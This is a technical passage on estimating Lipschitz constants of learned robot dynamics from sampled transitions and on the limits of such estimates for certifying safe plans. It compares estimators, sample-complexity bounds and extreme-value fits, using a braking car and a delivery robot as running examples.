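Malherbe and Vayatis bound the covering radius of n uniform samples in d dimensions. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is at most

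diameter · ((ln(n/δ) + d ln d)/n)^(1/d).

For a million samples in a six-dimensional unit cube, this gives 0.43 with 95% probability. They also note that no placement of the points can make the covering radius shrink faster than in proportion to n^(−1/d), so the number of points needed grows steeply with dimension for any layout, as it does for a grid.

High dimension also lowers the sampled slopes of functions that have no steep patch. Let h(z) be the first coordinate of z, so that L* = 1. The slope between two random points of a cube is the difference between their first coordinates, in absolute value, divided by the distance between the points. The squares of these ratios for all d coordinates add up to 1, so the mean square of each is 1/d, and a typical slope is about 1/√d. That is 0.41 in six dimensions and 0.1 in a hundred. Malherbe and Vayatis give a general version for the unit cube.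 If k is a Lipschitz constant of the function, the probability that two uniform random points have a slope above t·k is at most 5·exp(−c·d·t²), where c is a fixed number. They conclude that the number of evaluations needed to estimate the constant grows exponentially with the dimension.

Their own algorithm rounds the largest sampled slope up to the next value on a fixed list. They prove that after t uniform samples the rounded value is a valid Lipschitz constant with a probability of at least

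1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2) for even t,

where Γ is the probability that one random pair has a slope high enough to push the estimate up to a valid value. For the braking car and the list 1, 2, 4, 8, any slope above 2 leads to the valid estimate 4. Half of all random pairs have such a slope, so ten measurements give a probability of about 97%. If the top speed is 20.5 m/s instead of 20, L* is 4.1 and only 8 is valid. Reaching 8 takes a slope above 4, which only about 0.12% of random pairs have, and the formula now requires some 5,000 measurements for 95%. The theorem is correct in both cases, but an engineer who does not know L* cannot tell which case applies.

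### A trilemma for certified plans

Huang and colleagues show that the bump argument limits every method of certifying a plan, even those that don't use a Lipschitz constant. A certifier receives the model g, finitely many recorded transitions with a bound on their noise, and the plan, a fixed sequence of controls. It either abstains or returns a tube, which is a set of possible states for each time step. The tube is sound if it contains the path of every system consistent with the data. Huang and colleagues measure its width only in the coordinates that matter for safety, such as position.

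Their first theorem assumes that, for some smooth model error that fits the data, the plan passes through a state-control pair surrounded by a ball that contains no data and no other points on the path. Adding a bump of height a to one coordinate of the model error inside this ball gives one system, and subtracting the same bump gives another. Both systems agree with all the data, so a deterministic certifier returns the same result for both. Their paths coincide until they reach the ball and are 2a apart at the next step. If the bump affects a safety coordinate, a tube that contains both paths has a half-width of at least a. Since a can be arbitrarily large, a sound certifier must abstain or return a tube of unbounded width.

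Huang and colleagues call the consequence a trilemma. For such a plan, no deterministic certifier can simultaneously be sound, return a tube of finite width, and leave the model error unrestricted away from the data.

A delivery robot cannot jump a kilometre in a tenth of a second. We know this from physics, not from the recorded transitions, and it already restricts the model error. The theorem shows that every finite tube depends on some restriction of this kind, even if it is only a limit on the size of the error or an assumption about the probability distribution of the data.

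The second theorem adds such a restriction. The model error and its first and second derivatives now have known bounds, which limit the height of the bump. For every height a up to some positive limit, the half-width of a sound tube at the end of the plan is at least

a·‖P G e_k‖ − C·a².

Here e_k is the unit vector of the coordinate that the bump changes. The matrix G is the product of the Jacobians of the remaining steps and maps a small shift in the state after the bump to a shift in the final state. P selects the safety coordinates. C accounts for the nonlinearity of the later steps and is zero if they are affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

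Suppose the delivery robot's position grows by 0.1 times its velocity in each step, and an undetected bump could change its velocity by 0.2 m/s in either direction. The position is correct right after the bump, but ten steps later it is off by 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 metres, provided neither path meets the bump again. Every sound tube therefore has a half-width of at least 0.2 metres at that step.

A bound on the size of the model error limits the height of the bump by the same amount in every gap in the data. A bound on the error's first derivatives limits the height in proportion to the gap's radius, and a bound on its second derivatives limits it in proportion to the radius squared. With only a bound on size, tubes are finite, but more data cannot narrow them at unrecorded points. Derivative bounds let the tube shrink as data fill the gap, though its width stays positive as long as a gap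 remains on the path. For a six-state vehicle model, the minimum tube width was positive for all 64 computed combinations of time step and coordinate, and the largest value was 0.039. These values are lower limits for every method, so they do not show how wide a practical tube has to be.

### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

Once there is a bound on the second derivatives, one can ask how many samples it takes to estimate L* to a given accuracy. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, answer this for measurements with and without noise, and Huang's thesis sets out the theorems in full. The domain is a cube with sides of length M in d dimensions, and no second partial derivative exceeds K in absolute value. The algorithm may choose its n measurement points freely, and the measurements are exact. If its estimate of L* in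 the Euclidean norm is within ε for every such function, then

n ≥ (MK / (20ε))^d.

The product MK limits how much a partial derivative can change along one side of the cube. With MK = 1 and six dimensions, an accuracy of 0.005 requires at least a million samples, and an accuracy of 0.0025 at least 64 million. For an accuracy of 0.05, the lower bound is only one sample. The thesis did not optimise the factor 20, so the theorem is of little use for coarse estimates and mainly shows how fast the required number of samples grows as the estimate becomes more accurate.

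The bump argument suggests the exponent d. Any placement of n points leaves gaps roughly M/n^(1/d) wide. A bump whose second derivatives stay below K can change the slope inside such a gap by roughly K times the gap's width without changing any of the measurements.

Noise makes the problem much harder. For measurements at uniform random points with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the required number grows at least in proportion to

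σ² · M^d · K^(d+2) · log(MK/ε) / ε^(d+4)

as ε approaches zero. In six dimensions, halving ε then multiplies the number of samples by more than 1,000 instead of 64. This theorem concerns algorithms that must find a point where the function is almost as steep as anywhere. It holds only in the limit of small ε, so it gives no minimum for a particular accuracy. A least-squares estimator from the same work, LCLS, matches both growth rates, so nobody can improve on them except by constant factors.

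*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) handles noisy simulations without assuming a bound on second derivatives. Despite its title, it constructs a lower confidence bound, and it states that an upper bound cannot be estimated without sampling every point. The method runs the simulation several times at each of k random inputs and averages the results. For each candidate constant λ, it finds the function with that Lipschitz constant that best fits the averages, and measures the misfit in units of the estimated noise. The confidence bound is the smallest λ whose misfit is below a cutoff.

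With probability 1 − α, the true mean function's misfit is below the cutoff. Its Lipschitz constant, L*, therefore passes the test at least that often, and when it does, the confidence bound is at most L*. Keslin aims to show that the test eventually rejects every λ below L*. The assumptions include normally distributed noise with bounded variance, a compact domain and at least four runs at each input. The paper proves four lemmas towards this result but does not state a concluding theorem.

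Keslin also suggests that a large α yields an upper bound "in some sense", because the estimate then exceeds L* more often. With α = 0.95, however, the construction guarantees only that the estimate is below L* at least 5% of the time. The estimate can be below L* much more often than that, and almost always will be if the function has a bump in an unsampled gap.

### What a bound on curvature adds

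With a strong assumption, very few samples can be enough. Suppose an engineer knows that the stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2q), where the constant deceleration q is unknown. One exact measurement of 10 metres at 10 m/s then gives q = 5 m/s². Between 0 and 20 m/s, the slope v/q is largest at 20 m/s, so L* = 20/5 = 4.

A bound on the second derivative is weaker and applies to many more functions. Let h depend on one variable, let |h″| ≤ K, and let the samples lie a distance s apart, including both ends of the interval. The slope between two neighbouring samples is the average of h′ between them. Within this gap h′ can differ from its average by at most K·s/2, because it changes at a rate of at most K. Hence

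L* ≤ (largest slope between neighbours) + K·s/2.

For the braking car, K is 0.2. Samples every 5 m/s give 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, and samples every 1 m/s give 3.9 + 0.1 = 4. The bound is exact here because the second derivative is constant, but for most functions it would be somewhat too high.

This remedy requires K, which the samples cannot determine either, because a bump between them can raise the second derivative as well as the slope. If the engineer wrongly assumes K = 0.1, samples every 5 m/s give a supposed upper bound of 3.75, which is below L*. But the bound uses K multiplied by the spacing, so with dense data even a large overestimate of K raises it only slightly. With samples every 0.1 m/s and K overestimated tenfold, the bound is 3.99 + 0.1 = 4.09, only about 2% above L*.

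Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, prove a version for several variables. They study bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. They divide the unit cube into m bins per axis, take the average of the function in each bin, and compare every interior bin with its diagonal neighbours. Their estimate is m times the largest difference. If K bounds the curvature, with distances measured by the largest coordinate difference, then

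L* − 7K/m ≤ estimate ≤ L*.

Adding 7K/m to the estimate therefore gives a valid upper bound. The right-hand inequality follows from the sampled-slope argument, since diagonal neighbours are 1/m apart in this norm. The proof of the left-hand inequality starts at the steepest point. An interior bin lies within 2/m of this point, and that bin's neighbour in the steepest direction lies within 3/m. By Taylor's theorem, curvature can reduce the difference between the two bins' averages by at most (K/2)(2² + 3²)/m² = 6.5K/m². Multiplying by m to get a slope gives a reduction of less than 7K/m.

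With K = 1, a correction of 0.07 requires 100 bins per axis, or 10,000 bins in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

The lemma uses exact averages, which engineers have to estimate from noisy measurements. Parada, Zhao and Chang (2026), in *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, give the additional error for measurements between 0 and 1. With E measurements per bin in d dimensions, it is at most

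m·√((2/E)·ln(2m^d/δ))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For ten bins per axis in two dimensions, keeping this error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 166,000 measurements per bin, or 16.6 million in total. Finer bins reduce the correction for curvature but increase the error from noise, because neighbouring averages lie closer together.

The algorithm of Parada and colleagues adds the noise term to its estimate but not the curvature term, because K is unknown. The result is an upper confidence bound only on the value that exact bin averages would give, although their introduction calls it a bound on the Lipschitz constant itself. When the bins are fine enough for their theorem to apply, it guarantees only that the result is at least L*/8 − 1. This is enough for a bandit algorithm, which uses the estimate only to set the resolution of a grid, so a value that is too low reduces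 the reward somewhat. A safety proof, however, could not validly use the estimate as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

For the model error f − g, K can be the sum of a curvature bound for the true dynamics f and one for the learned model g. Engineers can compute the bound for g from the network's weights if its activation functions are smooth. But many networks use ReLU activations, which make g piecewise linear, so its slope jumps where the pieces meet. If f is smooth, the slope of f − g jumps at the same points, and no finite K exists. The true dynamics can also have kinks, for example where a wheel begins to touch a kerb.

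## Estimating the constant from sampled slopes

Engineers who have neither equations nor a bound on curvature usually start from the sampled slopes and try to correct the errors in them. Several procedures do this, and some return estimates above L* in most tests, but none comes with a proof that its estimate is above L*.

### The largest slope times a safety factor

Huang traces most of these procedures back to an estimator that Strongin published in 1973. It computes the slope for every pair of samples, takes the largest and multiplies it by a safety factor r:

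L̂ = r · max ‖h(z_i) − h(z_j)‖ / ‖z_i − z_j‖.

With exact measurements, L̂ is a valid Lipschitz constant if and only if the largest sampled slope is at least L*/r. For the braking car, measurements every 5 m/s give a largest slope of 3.5. Using r = 1.2 raises this to 4.2, which is valid, but r = 1.1 gives 3.85, which is too small.

Multiplying the estimate by a factor r does not help, however large r is, if the samples miss the steep region. With 100 random positions in the delivery robot's corridor, all the slopes are zero in about 37% of cases, so the estimate remains zero. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, cite a 1992 theorem by Hansen, Jaumard and Lu as proof that estimates inflated this way are unreliable even for globally Lipschitz functions.

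An engineer who knows how long the steep stretch is can calculate a sufficient factor. Suppose that somewhere in the domain two points a distance D apart have a slope of L*, and that the covering radius b is less than D/2. The data then contain a slope of at least L*(D − 2b)/(D + 2b), as shown earlier, so the factor

r = (D + 2b)/(D − 2b)

is large enough. It equals 1.5 for b = D/10 and about 1.08 for b = D/50. But D has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the smallest puddle that could form on the floor.

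### Subtracting the noise

Suppose the sensor can misread the car's stopping distance by up to 0.5 metres. At 10.0 and 10.1 m/s the true distances are 10.0 and 10.2 metres. If the first reading is 0.5 metres too low and the second 0.5 metres too high, the slope between them is (10.7 − 9.5)/0.1 = 12, three times L*.

The usual remedy is the correction mentioned earlier, which subtracts twice the noise bound η from each output difference. Huang credits it to Novara and colleagues (2013) and to Calliess and colleagues (2020). Calliess (2017), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, an earlier preprint, writes the estimator as

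L̂ = max( L_min, max (‖y_i − y_j‖ − λ) / ‖z_i − z_j‖ ), with λ = 2η,

where L_min is any lower bound on L* that the engineer already knows, or zero. For the two readings above, the corrected slope is (1.2 − 1)/0.1 = 2, which is the true slope. If both readings had been exact, it would have been (0.2 − 1)/0.1 = −8, and the pair would have told the engineer nothing.

The correction can therefore push the estimate well below L*. If the reading at 20 m/s and one taken t m/s slower are both exact, the slope between them is 4 − t/10, and the correction lowers it by 1/t. The corrected slope is highest at t ≈ 3.2, where it is 3.37, so even exact readings at every possible speed would give an estimate 16% below L*. In general, if the slope changes at a rate of at most K, the best distance between two readings is about 2√(η/K), and the shortfall at that distance is at most 2√(ηK).

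The estimate gets closer to L* only when the two noise values in a close pair fall at opposite extremes. This is common with uniform noise but rare with noise that concentrates near zero. Huang notes that such noise could make convergence arbitrarily slow.

The estimate also depends heavily on η. If the engineer sets η even slightly too low, some close pairs will eventually differ by more than λ, and the estimate will grow without limit as data accumulate. If η is too high, the estimate settles below L*. For the car, using 0.55 metres instead of 0.5 limits the estimate to 3.8, no matter how many readings the engineer collects. In Huang's experiments, the estimator showed no sign of converging to L* when the assumed noise bound was 20% too high.

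In an example by Calliess, noise makes the raw estimate far too large. The function is |cos(2πx)| + x, with uniform noise of up to 0.5. The example estimates a Hölder constant, which is like a Lipschitz constant except that the output difference is divided by a power of the distance, here its square root. The raw estimate was 128 and the corrected one 2.4. The corrected estimate is slightly too low, because the function rises by 1.25 between x = 0.25 and x = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1.25/√0.25 = 2.5.

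### Which bounds survive an underestimate

Calliess inserts the corrected estimate into the envelopes of Milanese and Novara and predicts the midpoint between them. The method, LACKI, is "lazy" because it raises the constant only to the smallest value consistent with the readings, which is 0.4 in the earlier example with two readings.

The earlier bound on the midpoint's error, (L* + L)·b + 2η, holds even if this estimate is too low. Let z be an unrecorded point and z̄ a data point within b of it. The prediction changes by at most L̂·b between z and z̄, because the midpoint function has Lipschitz constant L̂. At z̄ the prediction is within λ/2 = η of the reading, which is within η of the true value. The true function changes by at most L*·b between z̄ and z. These add up to the bound with L = L̂, and no step requires L̂ to be at least L*. Calliess proves a similar result for a controller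 that learns while it runs. If its inputs stay bounded, the error of its one-step predictions eventually falls to at most 2η.

The bound contains L*, so an engineer who does not know L* cannot calculate a safety margin from it. Calliess's formula for the number of samples also depends on L*. Suppose L* = 1, the measurements are exact, and the samples are uniform in a unit cube, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference. In two dimensions, about 10,200 samples then guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability, but in six dimensions the formula requires about 26 billion. Both numbers would be higher for a larger L*.

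The envelopes are unreliable when the constant is too low. With exact measurements of the car every 5 m/s, L̂ is 3.5. At 17.5 m/s, the reading at 15 m/s gives a ceiling of 22.5 + 3.5 × 2.5 = 31.25 metres, and the reading at 20 m/s gives a floor of 40 − 3.5 × 2.5 = 31.25 metres. The true distance is 30.625 metres, which is below the floor, even though the envelopes meet, which would make the prediction exact if 3.5 were a valid constant.

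In every exact data set with a single output, if L̂ equals the largest slope between sampled points, the envelopes meet along the segment joining the two points with that slope. A safety filter that took its margin from the envelopes would have no margin on that segment, where the data are steepest.

### Least squares on small cells

Huang's own procedure, LCLS (Lipschitz Constant estimation by Least Squares regression), averages the noise instead of subtracting a bound on it. It divides the domain into small cells, takes several readings in each, and fits a linear function to each cell's readings by least squares. The estimate is the largest gradient norm among these fits.

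If the readings are exact and the function has one variable, the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of readings in the cell, so it never exceeds L*. For the braking car, with cells 1 m/s wide and evenly spaced readings, the steepest fit has a slope of 3.9.

Noise can make the estimate too high. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, 100 readings spread over a cell 1 m/s wide give its slope with a standard error of about 0.035. Halving the cell's width doubles the standard error, so the engineer would need four times as many readings per cell to compensate. Taking the maximum over all cells also tends to select one where noise raised the slope. Smaller cells therefore reduce the underestimate from curvature but increase the error from noise.

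In several dimensions, the readings must be well spread within each cell. Take h(x, y) = x²/2 on the unit square, where L* = 1, with exact readings at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.01). The plane through the three values has a slope of −12.5 in the y direction, although h does not depend on y. Huang's convergence theorems exclude such layouts by requiring readings in all parts of each cell.

LCLS is fast because its computing time grows linearly with the number of samples rather than quadratically. On a test function with three inputs and bounded noise, it came within 0.5 of L* in 8.5 seconds. The noise-corrected slope took about 4,000 seconds, even with the exact noise bound. But it needed fewer samples, which matters more for a robot if each transition requires an experiment.

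Given a known bound K on the second derivatives, Huang derives a correction that turns the LCLS estimate into a valid upper bound. If there is noise, the bound holds with a chosen probability. The constants are far too large for practical use, and Huang did not try to optimise them. For a square with sides of length M and MK = 1, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 4,100 cells per axis, or almost 17 million in total.

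### Estimating where the slopes end

Chakrabarty and colleagues treat the sampled slopes as random draws from a distribution whose upper end is L*. Their algorithm estimates this distribution by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sampled slope and averages the bumps. The algorithm then returns the largest slope at which the estimated density is at least β, a small threshold chosen by the user. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fit, selects the shape and width of the bumps.

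The bumps on the highest slopes extend beyond them, so the estimate can exceed every sampled slope. A smaller β gives a higher estimate, although a remark in the paper states the reverse. For a simulated pendulum with L* = 11.04 and 50 samples, the estimates were 11.14, 11.51 and 12.29 for β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The amount added depends on β and the width of the bumps, not on what the function does between the samples, so the method is best understood as another way of choosing a safety margin. In the corridor where every sampled slope is zero, it would return roughly the width of one bump.

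The method did well in tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran it 100 times on each of five functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples and β = 0.01 or 0.0001. Every estimate was above L*, and the averages were 0.5% to 15% too high. On a linear system with 20 states and 500 samples, the estimate was 0.43 and L* was 0.34. These are favourable cases, since 100 samples cover an interval densely and a linear function is equally steep everywhere.

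The paper describes its estimates as holding "with high probability", but its theorem proves something weaker. For a twice differentiable function of d variables and n uniform samples, at least one sampled slope is

at least (1 − δ)L* − C₀δ, with a probability of at least 1 − 3·exp(−κnδ^(2d−1)).

The proof relies on finding two samples close to the steepest point, one almost directly uphill from it and one almost directly downhill. The theorem limits how far the largest sampled slope can fall short of L*, but it does not show that the kernel estimate exceeds L*. An engineer who knew C₀ and κ could rearrange the inequality into an upper confidence bound on L*, but C₀ depends on the curvature near the steepest point. Halving δ at the same probability requires 2^(2d−1) times as many samples, or 2,048 times as many in six dimensions.

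The difference matters because Chakrabarty and colleagues use the estimate to design a controller. They split the dynamics into a linear part and an unknown part φ, and look for a linear feedback that stabilises the system for every φ with Lipschitz constant L̂. They prove that a controller designed with an overestimate also meets the stability condition for L*, and point out that one designed with an underestimate might not.

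For example, suppose a system has a single state and the feedback leaves the next state equal to 0.6x + φ(x), with φ(0) = 0. An estimate of L̂ = 0.3 would imply that |φ(x)| is at most 0.3|x|, so the state would shrink by at least 10% per step. But if the true constant L* is 0.5 and φ(x) = 0.5x, the state grows by 10% per step. An overestimate can be much less harmful. In the pendulum experiment, the controllers designed with 11.14 and 12.29 produced similar trajectories.

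### Local slopes recomputed at every step

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* avoids a global estimate. Its filter interpolates a control from nearby states for which it has stored a safe control and a safe next state. To bound how far the next state could deviate from the stored one, it uses a local constant for the control and similar constants for the state, described earlier, which come from small changes to each state component. In the paper's case study, an aircraft wing with five states, the state constants take six evaluations every millisecond.

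A constant estimated from sampled slopes can be too small if the slope is steeper nearby. For the braking car, the slope of stopping distance against speed is 1.0 at 5 m/s. Using 1.0 as the constant implies that the stopping distance at 6 m/s is at most 1.0 metre longer than at 5 m/s, but it is 1.1 metres longer.

The procedure also requires evaluating the dynamics at states the machine is not in. This is impossible on a real machine, so it requires a model, although the paper presents its filter as working without access to one. If the model is learned, the constants describe the learned model g, not the true dynamics f.

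The filter's check has another problem, which exact local constants would not solve. For state component i, it bounds the deviation by

(1 + T·L_i)·|x_i − x̄_i| + T·L_u·‖u − ū‖,

where T is the length of a time step, L_i and L_u are the local constants, and x̄ and ū are the stored state and control. This formula ignores differences in the other components. Suppose the delivery robot is at the stored position and uses the stored control but drives 1 m/s faster. The formula then gives a deviation of zero for the position, but after a tenth of a second the robot is 0.1 metres from where the stored transition ended. The 1,000 simulated runs compared controllers by overshoot, settling time and smoothness, so they say little about whether the bound held.

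### Choosing samples, pairs and the factor

The procedures need different inputs, and they err in different ways.

| Procedure | Input besides the data | Computing effort for n samples | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope times r | Safety factor | About n²/2 slopes | Either, depending on r and the noise |
| Noise-corrected slope | Noise bound | About n²/2 slopes | Never above L* if the noise bound is correct |
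| LCLS | Division into cells | Proportional to n | Low from curvature, high from noise |
| Kernel density | Threshold β | About n²/2 slopes | Usually above the largest sampled slope, but possibly below L* |
| Local finite differences | A model to evaluate, step size | One extra evaluation per state component at each time step | Too low if the function is steeper nearby |

The location of the samples often matters more than the choice of procedure. If the engineers test the car only up to 15 m/s, no slope exceeds 3, however many measurements they take. Chakrabarty and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the function is as steep somewhere in the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex set that contains them) as it is anywhere outside. The data cannot confirm this assumption, but it holds for 1.5 sin(q), for example, if the hull contains q = 0.

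To estimate the Lipschitz constant of the model error f − g, the engineer should use transitions that g was not fitted to. If g fits its training data perfectly, the error is zero at every training point, so every slope between those points is also zero.

Whether to use close or distant pairs depends on the noise. With exact measurements of a function of one variable, a slope between distant points is an average of the slopes between neighbours, so sorting the samples and comparing neighbours is enough. In higher dimensions, other samples rarely lie on the line between two points, so distant pairs can add information. When the measurements are noisy and there is no reliable bound on the noise, a simple precaution is to ignore pairs closer than some minimum distance. For the car with errors of up to 0.5 metres, using only pairs at least 3 m/s apart limits the overshoot to 1/3, but slopes over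 such distances can fall about 0.3 below the steepest slope.

A function with several inputs or outputs can have one constant or several. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate one for each output. If these are valid, the square root of the sum of their squares is a valid constant for the whole function in the Euclidean norm, though it may be larger than necessary. For example, constants of 3 and 4 give 5, but L* may be only 4 if the two outputs are steep in different places. For the inputs, the largest of the separate slopes can be too small. The function a + b has a slope of 1 in each input, but its Euclidean L* is √2. To bound each output component separately, the engineer needs a constant for each input-output pair, as in the matrices of Strong and colleagues.

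One way to choose the safety factor is to calculate the estimate from half of the data and check whether any slope in the other half exceeds it. If one does, the factor was too small. If none does, the estimate may still be too low in regions that neither half samples. Another way is to build a simulation with known equations, sample it in the same way as the real machine, and compare its L* with the largest sampled slope. The resulting factor carries over only if the real machine's steep regions are no easier to miss than the simulation's.

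No choice of the factor r can be certified from the data alone. By the bump argument, for any r, some functions steeper than L̂ fit the same data. Raising r from 1.5 to 3 excludes some of these functions and doubles the part of the safety margin that depends on L, but a proof still needs outside knowledge to rule out the rest.

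## Extreme-value estimates and what their probability means

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the largest observed values to estimate how large a quantity can become. Hydrologists apply it to yearly flood levels, and several groups in robotics and control apply it to sampled slopes. Unlike a safety factor, it can give a probability that an estimate is at least L*. That probability depends on assumptions that data can contradict but not prove.

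### Fitting a distribution to the largest slopes

Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz Constant of a Function*, developed the method for functions of one variable. Yang and colleagues suggest it as a source for the constant that their exploration algorithm needs, and describe how it works on recorded transitions:

1. Draw n pairs of transitions at random and compute the slope of each pair.
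2. Keep only the largest of these slopes.
3. Repeat this m times to obtain m batch maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L*.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most y as

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here a is the endpoint, b > 0 sets the width and c > 0 sets the shape. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which selects the values of a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.

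The reason for using this family is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also uses to estimate Lipschitz constants. Suppose the distribution of the batch maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit is not a single point. Then the limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. Only the last has an upper endpoint.

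For the braking car, one can check the theorem by hand. Two speeds drawn uniformly between 0 and 20 m/s give a slope above 4 − t with probability t²/8, for t up to 2. The largest of n independent slopes is therefore at most 4 − t with probability

(1 − t²/8)^n ≈ exp(−n·t²/8).

This is a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 4, c = 2 and b = √(8/n). With n = 100 pairs per batch, the average maximum is about 3.75, and only about 12% of batches exceed 3.9. But we can estimate the upper endpoint from how the maxima thin out as they approach it, and a fit to many maxima puts it close to 4.

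Even in this ideal case, the fitted endpoint varies between sets of batches and can fall below 4. A user who wants an overestimate has to add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit. The procedure Yang and colleagues describe has no such margin, although their algorithm may delete the true next state if the constant is too low.

Many authors check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value y, the test compares G(y) with the fraction of observed maxima that are at most y, and records the largest difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the maxima came from the fitted distribution. If it is below 0.05, they reject the fit.

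### A planner with three estimated constants

Knuth and colleagues built the planner in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* on fits of this kind. Their trusted domain is the union of balls of radius r around the training points. Inside it, the model error is at most ε = L·r + e, the bound derived earlier with r as the covering radius. They estimate L, the Lipschitz constant of f − g, from transitions held out from training. Their estimate is the fitted endpoint plus a small margin, which is intended to make the estimate exceed the true constant with probability ρ = 0.975.

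The planner requires L to be below 1. The reason is its rule, described earlier, of staying at least ε inside the domain's boundary. A point within r − ε of a training point always satisfies this rule. Such points exist only if ε is smaller than r, which means

L·r + e < r, or r > e/(1 − L).

If L is 1 or more and there is any error at the training points, no radius r can exceed ε, because enlarging the balls raises ε at least as fast as r. With L = 0.5 and e = 0.1, r must exceed 0.2. A radius of 0.3 gives ε = 0.25, so the plan has to stay within 0.05 of the training points.

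To stop errors from accumulating, the planner uses a model of the form g₀(x) + g₁(x)u and requires at least as many controls as states. After every step, the controller solves for the control that would return the robot to the plan in one step if the model were exact. The real state then stays within ε of the plan. The planner must check in advance that such a control will exist, which also requires Lipschitz constants for g₀ and g₁. If the three estimates are independent and each is valid with probability 0.975, all three are valid with probability 0.975³, or about 0.93. Without independence, the probability is still at least 0.925, because the three failure probabilities of 0.025 add up to 0.075.

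Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a two-dimensional system, a six-state quadrotor, and a seven-joint arm. The table gives the results when the controller corrected errors at each step. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests gave p-values between 0.37 and 0.58.

| System | Samples for estimating L | Fitted endpoint | ε | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
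| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| Arm, no obstacles | 275 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Arm, with obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

A planner that ignored the trusted domain had maximum errors of 15.2 on the two-dimensional system and 153 on the quadrotor. When the planner used the trusted domain, the quadrotor avoided all obstacles in 500 runs. These results are good evidence for staying near the training data.

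A tracking error that stays below ε is weaker evidence for the estimated constants. The error can remain below ε even if L is too small, for example because no plan passes through the region where the model error is steepest. For the quadrotor, ε was about twelve times the worst error, so the runs would have looked the same with a much smaller declared constant. In the two-dimensional system and the arm's obstacle task, the worst error stayed below ε but came within 7% and 4% of it, respectively.

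The paper's title originally contained "Guaranteed", which became "Probabilistic Guarantees" in the published version. The new wording is more accurate, but it does not specify what the probability refers to.

### What the 97.5% assumes

The number ρ describes repeated sampling. If engineers repeated the fit many times on new data, and the batch maxima followed a reverse Weibull distribution, about 97.5% of the declared values would be at least L*. The robot uses one declared value for all its plans, so if that value is too low, every plan relies on a false bound. The 97.5% therefore cannot be read as the share of the robot's runs that are safe.

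By the earlier argument with cells and bumps, no procedure can give a useful upper confidence bound for every Lipschitz function. The assumption about the distribution of the maxima must therefore exclude some functions, including functions with small steep patches. The earlier six-dimensional patch fills a millionth of the volume. A hundred batches of 100 pairs use 20,000 points, and the probability that all of them miss the patch is about 98%. If they do, the maxima, the fit, the p-value and the estimate are the same as without the patch, however steep it is.

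The limit theorem still applies to such a function, but its approximation holds only for much larger batches. A batch would need about half a million pairs to contain one point from the patch on average. With smaller batches, the maxima can closely follow a reverse Weibull curve whose endpoint is the one for the rest of the domain. The data do not show whether the batches are large enough.

A finite L* also does not guarantee a reverse Weibull limit. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022), which designs controllers from sampled transitions, infers this limit because the slopes are bounded and the other two families have no upper endpoint. But the limiting distribution can lack an upper endpoint even when the slopes are bounded. For example, if a slope exceeds L* − t with probability exp(−1/t) for small t, slopes near L* are so rare that the rescaled maxima approach a Gumbel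 distribution. The inference needs an additional assumption about how quickly slopes become rare near L*. The car satisfies this assumption because its probability of a slope above L* − t is t²/8.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot fill these gaps. With 100 maxima, it rejects at the 5% level only if the two curves differ somewhere by more than about 0.14. In practice it rejects even less often, because the curve was fitted to the same maxima. The test is also least sensitive at the upper end, which determines the endpoint, because both curves are close to 1 there. A p-value of 0.56 means that the test found no clear discrepancy, not that the fit has a 56% probability of being right. It also gives no information about regions without samples.

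Independent batch maxima are difficult to obtain from few data. The arm's 275 samples contain at most 137 pairs with no point in common, enough for ten batches of 13. More or larger batches would have to reuse points, which makes the maxima depend on one another. Drawing more batches from the same points makes the fit look more certain without adding information about the function. The arm's data also came from an expert's trajectories and small random changes around them, so they cover only the neighbourhood of those trajectories.

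More input variables make the extrapolation longer. Let h again be the first coordinate, with L* = 1, and let the directions between paired points be uniformly random. About one pair in 27 has a slope above 0.9 in four dimensions, compared with about one in 36,000 in twelve, the number of state and control variables of the quadrotor. The shape parameter c of the limit distribution is (d − 1)/2 for this function. In twelve dimensions, c is 5.5 and the endpoint lies 4.8 standard deviations above the average batch maximum, compared with 1.9 for the car, where c = 2. A small error in the fitted shape therefore moves the endpoint much further for h in twelve dimensions than for the car. When c is 2 or below, as it is for h in four dimensions, where c = 1.5, the usual formula for the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate no longer applies.

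### CLEVER and the staircase

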